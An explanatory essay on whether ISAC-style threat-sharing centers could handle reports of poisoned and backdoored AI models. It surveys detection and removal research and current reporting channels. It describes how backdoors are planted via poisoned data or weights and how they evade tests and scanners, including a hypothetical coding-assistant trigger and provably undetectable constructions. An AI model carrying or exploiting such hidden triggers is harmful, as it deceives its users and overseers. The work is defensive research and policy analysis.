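# Would industry threat-sharing centers work for reporting poisoned and backdoored AI models?

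## Sharing centers, poisoned models and backdoors

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organizations in one sector exchange warnings about attacks. Banks, electric utilities, hospitals and American state governments each have one. When a bank finds new malicious software on its network, it can report it to the center, whose analysts check the report and warn the other banks. The US government and several researchers have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, an AI-ISAC. The reports it shares could include ones about poisoned models, which someone has secretly altered so that they misbehave.

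### Where ISACs came from, and who pays for them

The idea of industry threat-sharing centers dates from May 22, 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), an order on protecting systems essential to the American economy, such as power, banking and telecommunications, many of which were run by private companies. Clinton told officials to avoid new regulation where they could and to encourage the owners to set up a center of their own design. The center would collect companies' reports of attacks and weaknesses, remove sensitive details, and pass the rest to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. Clinton named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal health agency, as a possible model. The new center would have technical experts and a library of past cases, and would not regulate or police its members.

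Clinton's order provided for a single center, but industry built one per sector. The first opened in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reported that by January 2001 the technology industry was launching the fourth, backed by 19 companies. The council, which coordinates the centers, now has 28 member organizations and admitted a body for American schools in July 2026.

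The White House also commissioned studies of the obstacles it expected: companies' liability for what they shared, laws that hindered sharing, trade secrets, and government warnings too secret to pass on. In 2015 Congress was still debating bills to ease companies' legal worries, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* describes.

Members of sharing centers usually pay fees. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, sorts firms into nine tiers by industry and size. According to FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits*, a firm in the lowest tier gets one user license for the alert system, while a firm in the highest gets unlimited licenses. The two lowest tiers get no automated feed of warnings, and the next three pay extra for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, fees in 2015 ranged from zero to $49,950 a year. Despite the low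 entry fees, New York State found that only 25% of its small banking organizations were members, compared with 60% of the large ones.

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) was free for state and local governments for more than 20 years because the federal government funded it. The Department of Homeland Security canceled the funding in 2025, and the center began charging fees. By mid-June 2026 its membership had dropped from 18,574 organizations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Fees would probably matter less to an AI-ISAC made up of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but they would matter a good deal if the center also tried to recruit the schools, hospitals and small software firms that use those models.

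An ISAC also has to decide whom to exclude. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* bar regulators and supervisors from its channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. This is presumably because few banks would describe a break-in if their supervisor could see the report.

### The path of one warning

Suppose a bank's security team finds a malicious program on an employee's laptop. From it the team can draw indicators, which are pieces of technical evidence that let other defenders look for the same attack. Examples in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the US standards agency's handbook, include the internet address of the server that controls the program, the subject line of the email that delivered it, and the file's hash. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from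 a file's contents. Identical copies of a file have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one.

The bank can submit these through FS-ISAC's alert system, or send them by chat, by email list or straight to the center's analysts. Under FS-ISAC's rules the report then goes through these steps:

1. Software confirms who sent the report, pulls out the indicators, and compares them with earlier reports and with outside threat databases.
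2. An analyst assesses the submission and prepares an alert.
3. The center sends the alert to groups of members that it has set up by region, tier or interest. It leaves out the bank's name unless the bank has agreed to appear.
4. Members with an automated feed receive the indicators in a form that their security tools can read directly.

A second bank loads the hash into its own tools, which block the file or find a copy that arrived earlier. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, whom Johnson and colleagues quote, described the aim as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". This works because the second bank only needs to know whether it has the same file, not how the program works or who wrote it.

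Companies may report more when nobody can identify them, but Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients may have less confidence in a warning from an unknown source. Without the bank's name, recipients also can't tell whether two warnings come from two victims or from one victim reporting twice.

Each warning also carries a label that limits how far a recipient may share it. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government body created in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of security teams, now maintains the protocol. The current version dates from August 2022 and has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

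| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the sender's permission. FS-ISAC treats anything without a label as AMBER. Its AMBER is narrower than FIRST's because it allows sharing with a member's own staff and contracted service providers but not with clients. A bank that leaves FS-ISAC must still keep the information it received confidential.

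FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization. On a literal reading, this excludes a company that rents a coding assistant from an AI developer. So a developer that learned of a flaw in its own model through an AMBER warning might need the sender's permission before telling its customers.

### Poisoned models and backdoors

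Programmers write ordinary software as code that other programmers can read. An AI model instead learns its behavior from examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, until the model produces the right kind of output, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by reading those numbers.

Model poisoning means deliberately corrupting a model through its training data, its training process or its weights. The attacker may only want to make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this sabotage in *AI Integrity* and expect ordinary performance tests to catch it fairly easily. A model that works well but also serves the attacker is more worrying. Attackers usually achieve this with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the model shows only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation.

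A hypothetical coding assistant writes sound code for nearly everybody, but when a file contains the phrase "heron ledger", it writes login pages with a subtle flaw that lets an outsider in without a password. Heron Ledger is one company's internal name for its payment system. Testers at the assistant's developer never type the phrase, so the assistant passes every test. The attacker knows which flaw to look for, but the company's programmers see working code with the sort of mistake a tired colleague might make.

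Banerjee and Aarne imagine a larger attack of this kind, in which a coding agent plants bugs only in American software and keeps their number within the normal range for AI-written code. They add that an attacker could require two triggers at once, so that the backdoor stays dormant even if a tester happens to find one.

How the flaw got into the assistant matters a great deal for reporting, because each route leaves different evidence with different people.

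The attacker might have poisoned public training data. Developers gather enormous amounts of text and code from the internet, so the attacker could publish code in which "heron ledger" appears beside the flawed login page and wait for developers to collect it. The attacker needs no access to the developer, but can't be sure which companies will collect the pages or whether their filters will discard them. Banerjee and Aarne report that a lone security researcher used public code in this way against DeepSeek's R1 model. Of all the routes, this one looks most like the bank's problem, because several developers may have collected the same pages and one of them can send the others the web address.

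The attacker might instead have tampered with fine-tuning data, the smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples that a developer uses to train a model further after the main training. Business customers often fine-tune models on their own examples too. Corrupting such a set usually takes an insider, a stolen password or a dataset that the victim downloaded without checking. The evidence is then inside one company, so other companies may have no copy of the data to search. To warn them, the victim has to admit to a breach. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data, in either the main training or fine-tuning, the primary route of attack and give other routes lower priority.

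An attacker can alter a model's weights directly, without getting bad data into the developer's training set. An intruder could replace the finished model on the developer's server. If the developer offers its weights for public download, an attacker can train a backdoor into a copy and post it under a similar name. Comparing hashes will show that a file differs from the developer's original, provided that someone has a trustworthy original to compare. It won't show what the change does, and it won't detect poisoning that was already in the original, because the hashes will match.

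Malicious code hidden in a model file is different from a learned backdoor, though news reports may call both "malicious models". Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can hold program instructions as well as weights, and the computer may run those instructions as soon as someone opens the file. They might steal passwords while the model behaves normally. Because this is ordinary malware, a scanner can look for it, a hash identifies the file, and an existing ISAC could already send out the warning. A format that stores only numbers prevents this attack but doesn't stop a learned backdoor, which also consists of numbers.

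### What "work" would mean

Having many members and sending many alerts doesn't show that a sharing center makes anyone safer. Johnson and colleagues want indicators to be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable, which is a better standard but covers only the warning itself. Sharing would have to pass four tests to work for poisoned models.

1. Members make reports. Somebody must first notice the backdoor, and then decide that telling others is worth the trouble. An American ISAC for the food industry closed because too little information came in, according to the Congressional Research Service.

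2. The reports reach those exposed in time. For the coding assistant, this means the developer, any other developer that collected the same poisoned pages, and the company with the payment system, which might belong to no AI body whatever. The clock also starts before the report does. In the scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, nine months pass before the developer's researchers discover the attack. An alert one hour later would be fast by any ISAC's standard, and nine months of suspect code would already be in use.

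3. Recipients can act on them. Outside information is worth something only to an organization equipped to use it, as Johnson and colleagues note. If the alert contains the phrase "heron ledger", a company can search its files for it. If it contains only the news that the assistant has a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the company can stop using the assistant or recheck everything the assistant wrote, and both are expensive. Another developer can delete the poisoned pages before its next training run, but deleting them does nothing for a model that has already learned from them.

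4. Harm falls by more than the sharing costs. The costs include fees and analysts' time, false alarms that drive companies away from a sound model, and whatever attackers learn if a report leaks. The benefit is harder to count, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Representatives of the ISACs themselves told government auditors that the benefits of sharing "are often difficult to discern", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, while the risks and costs are direct.

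The result of the last test depends partly on who does the counting. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Kentucky left the MS-ISAC after state officials decided that membership was not an effective return on investment. That may be right for Kentucky, but a member that acts on a warning also makes it harder for the attack to spread to others, and a state that reviews only its own programs has no reason to count that protection. If thousands of companies use a backdoored model, most of the benefit of reporting it might go to companies other than the one that reports it.

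## What a report of a poisoned model could contain

A bank that finds a malicious file already has most of its report, because the file is the evidence. To report a poisoned model, somebody has to notice odd behavior, confirm that it is a backdoor, trace how it got in, extract something that other companies can search for, and tell them what to do. Malware analysts go through the same steps, but each one is harder for a model, and the odd behavior may never be noticed.

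### Noticing the behavior

Malware usually does something a computer can log, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or changing files it shouldn't. A backdoored model runs on the same machines in the same way whether or not the trigger is present, and only its output changes.

An attacker can create such a model with very little poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, including repeats, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Bigger models got proportionally more text, as is usual, and each model's text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times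 as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. It also scored about as well on standard tests as a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer that ran only those tests would have found no backdoor to report.

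Larger models may be easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne report that Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models and found that larger ones learn harmful behavior more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues consider this consistent with their results and expect larger models trained on more data to become increasingly susceptible.

Still, the 250 figure may not hold for a commercial assistant. The largest model tested was small by frontier developers' standards, the planted behaviors were simple, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

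If the number is nearly constant, a large developer can't dismiss a small one's warning just because its own training set is much bigger, since the same pages may be enough to poison both. A company could also attach all 250 documents to its report. They averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so together they are about as long as three or four novels.

Someone has to notice that a model has been poisoned before anyone can report it. In the case of DeepSeek's R1, the account comes from the person who planted the text, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as established that the text let users get around the model's safety rules, but they cite only a write-up that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so outsiders can test whether a given phrase gets past the safety rules. To show that the planted text is the reason, someone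 would have to find it in the training data and compare R1 with a copy trained without it, and probably only DeepSeek could do that. A sharing center could fairly pass the case on as plausible but unconfirmed.

### Confirming that it is a backdoor

A malware analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does, and a colleague with the same file can repeat the test. A flawed login page from a coding assistant is weaker evidence of an attack, because assistants write flawed code even when no one has tampered with them. The developer has to show that the flaw appears with the trigger and not without it. This is easy once the developer knows that the trigger is "heron ledger", so much detection research tries to find the trigger, or at least detect that one exists.

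The largest public effort to detect poisoned models was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government evaluators tested them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes far more computing but was arguably the program's most successful method.

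The scores depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. In a 2024 round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed only a slight drop. The bad result matters more than its small sample suggests, because an attacker who reaches thousands of users may be content with a backdoor that works one time in three.

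The program also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Detectors flagged clean models for this reason. A report therefore has to separate the claim that a trigger works from the claim that an attacker planted it, because the first doesn't prove the second. Reese and colleagues consider the whole problem unsolved for large language models, and the program didn't cover frontier models.

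A team at Microsoft got better results on a narrower problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behavior. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs. Some of them repeat training examples, including poisoned ones.
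2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by their effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and become unusually certain of what to write next.
4. It adds the top ten to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. On a task closer to the coding assistant, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, it found five of six. All the backdoors used fixed phrases as triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the method may miss triggers that depend on context.

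*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for defenders who have the weights and know which bad behavior they are worried about, but have no training data and no clean copy for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three of the methods search for a trigger using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. These methods never recovered the real trigger, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. A much simpler method, trying candidates one by one, ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 settings. But the researchers had put the real trigger in the pool of about 24,000 candidates, so this result shows that a defender can recognize a trigger, which is easier than finding one.

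Recognition also failed in some models. In one, 97% of random strings produced the bad behavior, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. This is also a reason for caution about DeepSeek, since a phrase that gets past a model's safety rules may work even if no one planted text to make it work. Hughes and colleagues did, however, find an internal measurement that separated most planted triggers from accidental ones.

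Triggers that consist of a meaning or a situation are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behavior to a trigger such as "the year is 2028", and succeeded in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that identifies a trigger approximately. One test model ignored its safety rules when a prompt was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to requests framed as old-fashioned role-play, though none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor. A human investigator could use such a clue, but it wouldn't enable a security tool to block anything.

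### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company screens 1,000 models from a public library, and one of them is poisoned. Its test catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, the test will flag 0.9 poisoned models and about 10 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models will be poisoned.

Even the 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would produce the same result about a quarter of the time. To establish a rate of 1%, researchers would need to test several hundred clean models.

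If the company reported every alarm, the center's members would receive about ten false accusations against somebody's product for each true one. Running a second test of the same quality on only the flagged models would raise the share of real alarms to about 89%, provided that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. But the same natural shortcut could cause a false alarm in both. Using tests that work in different ways should help, and the TrojAI evaluators got better results from combining several teams' detectors than from combining one team's.

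Suppose an alert from the center has narrowed the suspects to ten models, one of which is poisoned. The same test now gives, on average, 0.9 real alarms and 0.09 false ones, so about 91% of alarms are real. A sharing center could narrow the search in a way that better scanners alone can't. Even a vague warning, such as "look at models fine-tuned on this dataset", makes a mediocre test worth running.

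### What tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The paper proves two separate results, which rest on different assumptions.

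The first covers a tester who can send inputs to the model but can't look inside. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even with the original model for comparison, the tester can't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. An attacker can add this backdoor to any model. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which rests on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this underlying assumption as minimal, and much of modern cryptography depends on it.

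The second result covers a tester who has the weights, the training data, and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers, yet no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, among them finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). It also applies only to two simple kinds of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that these have a single layer, with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tried the construction on a real architecture. Later researchers extended the result to language models using much heavier cryptography, which is not yet practical.

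If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general test that clears every model an untrusted party has trained, but they don't show that anyone can hide a perfect backdoor in a commercial assistant. A report can give evidence that a model has a backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing will always be weaker evidence that the model has none.

Someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the signature backdoor still can't produce a new one. An alert listing known inputs would therefore let recipients block only those.

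An attacker who only plants text on the internet can't do this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the poisoned examples' labels, meaning the choice of which examples get the bad response. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

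Kaneko's proof doesn't help anyone notice a backdoor, and it doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs or edit the weights. The defender also needs examples of the backdoor firing, which may be the best argument for pooling reports. One customer may see a backdoor fire three times without recognizing a pattern, but if thirty customers pooled their cases, the developer might have enough to work out what triggers it. Malware analysts rarely need pooled reports, because one copy of the file is enough.

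### Tracing the cause

After a break-in, investigators can often follow logs from the infected laptop back to an email, but a model's weights contain no record of which document it learned a behavior from. If the developer knows the trigger and has kept its training data, it can search the data for the phrase, find the poisoned pages, and look up where they came from, which might take an afternoon for "heron ledger".

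A backdoor's trigger does not have to appear in the training data. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then set it off with "Joe Biden", which the poisoned examples never contained. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the response appeared in its training text. A developer that searched only for the trigger would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that its data was clean.

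Investigators often have no training data to search. A company that downloads a model usually gets only the weights, and an insider may have deleted the poisoned files. The first step of Microsoft's scanner, which makes a model leak its training examples, can help. When Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with 12 poisoned models, the examples that most often came out nearly verbatim all contained the trigger. An investigator could search the web for such text and perhaps find the page it came from.

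The evidence is also spread among different companies. Customers have the bad outputs, the developer has the weights and perhaps the data, and the site that hosted the poisoned pages has a record of which account uploaded them. The bank's security team could write its whole report alone, but a complete report on the coding assistant would need evidence from at least two companies, and possibly from a third that belongs to no security body.

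### What other companies could search for

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible indicators for AI. It proposes looking for suspicious weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts. Its concrete examples are more familiar: some internet addresses and the hashes of four files from two collections on Hugging Face, a public library of models. These describe malicious model files, which are a job for ordinary malware scanners, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Krawczyk and colleagues leave designing and testing indicators for learned backdoors to future research.

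The table below ranks six items a report could include by how useful each is likely to be outside the company that found it. The ranking assumes that the attacker poisoned public data.

| Indicator | Who could use it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text | Any developer that can search its training data | Rewording |
| Source domain or repository | Any developer that recorded where its data came from | Copies on other sites |
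| Trigger | Customers, who can search their own files, and developers, who can test their own models | Variants, or a different trigger for each victim |
| Dataset hash | Companies that downloaded the identical file | Any change to the file |
| Weight hash | Companies that hold the identical model file | Further training or compression |
| Activation pattern | Companies that run the same model and can read its internal values | A different model |

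Poisoned text comes first because many developers collect the same parts of the internet, and a copied page keeps its wording when its address changes. If the attacker instead corrupted one company's private fine-tuning data, the top two rows are of little use. The trigger is then the most useful item because every customer of that model can search for it.

A dataset hash matches only exact copies, so it fails when developers filter or repackage what they download. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest using similarity hashing, a technique from malware analysis that gives similar files similar codes. It could link a slightly altered dataset or model to a known bad one. But a company's own harmless fine-tuning also produces a slightly altered model, so similarity alone can't show that a model is poisoned.

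Some backdoors also respond to variants of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues broke one trigger into its five tokens and tried random selections of them. In a small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also worked. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor meant for Joe Biden. Such backdoors are easier to confirm, because a tester who gets close to the trigger may see the behavior, but harder to block, because a filter for the exact phrase "heron ledger" could miss a variant that also works. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly did not respond to similar-looking triggers, so a recipient can't assume that variants will work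 or that they won't. A good report would list which variants the developer tried and which of them worked.

An activation pattern is a regularity in the values that a model computes while it processes text. The TrojAI evaluators trained simple classifiers on these values in 40 poisoned models, using examples with and without the trigger. The median score for detecting an active backdoor was 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were lower, averaging about 0.87, when the bad output could come at any point after the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the internal features that reveal a trigger don't necessarily control the behavior, so switching them off may not stop it.

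Such a classifier works only on the model it came from, because another developer's model arranges its internal values differently. It could still be valuable for a popular open-weight model, since thousands of companies may run the same weights and could all install it. Recipients might not need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which classifiers built from generic contrasting statements scored above 0.99 without examples of the trigger, though researchers had made the backdoored models for the purpose.

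### What a recipient can do

A company that receives a malware report can block the file, delete any copies, and restore the affected machines from backup. The remedies for a poisoned model depend on who receives the report.

A developer that has already trained on the poisoned pages can go back to a version of the model saved before then, if it kept one, and retrain from there without them. This is the cleanest remedy but also the most expensive, particularly if the pages went in at the start of the main training run. Few developers would do it in response to an alarm with an 8% chance of being real.

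Developers will therefore want to repair the model they have. Reese and colleagues found methods that reduce a backdoor's success, but they consider complete removal unsolved because nobody can be certain that nothing is left. When Hughes and colleagues cut half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer from their models, the success rate of a backdoor against safety refusals fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter. When they cut 90% of the model, the success rate of another backdoor, which made models write negative answers, rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of random guessing.

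Further training is no more reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against deliberately difficult prompts made them harder to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, more specialized training has removed backdoors more successfully in some tested models, without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the developer can then use in its defenses. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without ever detecting it. The method works only for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns.

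Most recipients don't develop models and can't retrain them. The company with the payment system rents its assistant and never sees the weights. If the alert includes the trigger, the company can strip "heron ledger" from files before the assistant reads them, or switch to another assistant for that project. Replacing the model doesn't repair the login pages it has already written, so the company also needs to find all the code the assistant wrote in files containing the phrase and have somebody review it. The report must therefore identify which versions of the assistant had the backdoor, when customers could use them, and what the flaw looks like. A malware report may need dates too, but a file scanner can find the malware without them, while no scanner can reliably distinguish code written by a backdoored assistant from code with an honest mistake.

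If the trigger is unknown, customers have to recheck everything or give up the model, even if the alarm is false. The report should therefore explain how its sender reached the conclusion: whether somebody reproduced the behavior, with which prompts and how often, whether a clean version behaved differently, and whether the only evidence is a scanner's score. A hospital might reasonably suspend an assistant if somebody has reproduced the backdoor, but only ask its supplier for an explanation if there is nothing beyond a score.

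## Where AI companies can report today

As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC is still a plan. Frontier developers can warn one another about a poisoned model, businesses can warn others in their sector, and anyone can write to the government. No single channel reaches everyone who might hold the poisoned data, run the model or use its output.

People in the field consider this a serious gap. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked possible improvements to AI security. They put information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's researchers work for security firms that could profit from other items on the list, such as auditing, but information sharing offers those firms no obvious business.

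### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing to a sharing center for AI developers is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Its director, Chris Meserole, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member firms signed in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

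- weaknesses in frontier models, with data poisoning among the examples, alongside jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules);
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible and what indicators they left;
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

A report of a poisoned model therefore fits the agreement's terms, but it might fall outside its purpose, which is to manage major risks to national security and public safety. A backdoor that weakens one company's login pages may not seem like such a risk, though a developer that found one would have good reason to look for others.

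Only the Frontier Model Forum's member firms see what other members share. This is much narrower than the Forum's founding mandate, which *FMF Information Sharing* describes as connecting industry, civil society and government.

There is little public evidence of what members of the Frontier Model Forum have told each other. Early on, the Forum arranged briefings about work that members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum described no incident and gave no number of reports, so outsiders can't tell how often members warn each other. It named data poisoning as something members may share information about, but mentioned no case.

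The most specific exchange on record concerns model copying, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly using the Forum to share their methods for detecting Chinese companies that did this. This account is secondhand, from a business commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* that credits Bloomberg. By September, American developers were also warning the authorities about copying, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

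If the April account is right, fierce competitors will share security information when it suits them. But information about copying is easy to share, because copying hurts all three companies and none has to admit that its product is unsafe. A developer that reports a backdoor in its own model tells its competitors, and perhaps eventually its customers, that it sold a model an attacker had tampered with.

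The agreement doesn't include the government either. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to officials, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says developers' briefings to officials may be informal and depend on what both sides agree is useful to share. An agency that wanted to know whether the same poisoned pages had reached three developers might have to ask each one.

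In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, which might include xAI. Hosting sites and small developers would presumably have to wait.

### IT-ISAC, CISA and MITRE

The technology industry's center is IT-ISAC, whose launch Nextgov covered in 2001. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes frequent sharing of AI-related intelligence and dedicated forums for it. Other ISACs follow the same threats and exchange warnings through their national council. All of this concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, and IT-ISAC doesn't mention poisoned models.

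An existing ISAC could still distribute such a report. An alert containing the trigger phrase "heron ledger" is only text, so FS-ISAC could already send it to banks. The center's analysts would have more trouble checking it, because they probably have very little on file to compare a trigger phrase with. They would also need someone with access to the model to reproduce the behavior.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which tells companies how to report AI incidents. CISA wrote it mainly for its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together agencies, technology firms and infrastructure operators. The playbook lists what to include when voluntarily reporting an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and explains what CISA may do next, such as warning other partners.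 In principle, this channel has the widest reach, since CISA can contact other agencies, infrastructure operators and foreign governments. There is little public evidence of what companies have reported through it. CISA may also lack the staff to investigate a difficult report. In February 2026 it was trying to rebuild its depleted workforce, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, opened its AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, which makes it the easiest channel for a university, a hosting site or a foreign developer to use. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a group of participating organizations, which at launch included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC. MITRE has published little about the reports it has received. Its separate public catalog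 of attacks on AI, ATLAS, includes PoisonGPT, a model that researchers poisoned and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 as a demonstration.

Representative Delia Ramirez told a House hearing in June 2026 that laws in New York and California require AI labs to report safety incidents, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Such laws can hold a developer to account, but other developers don't necessarily learn the web address of a poisoned page as a result.

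### What happened to the AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to lead the work with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out.

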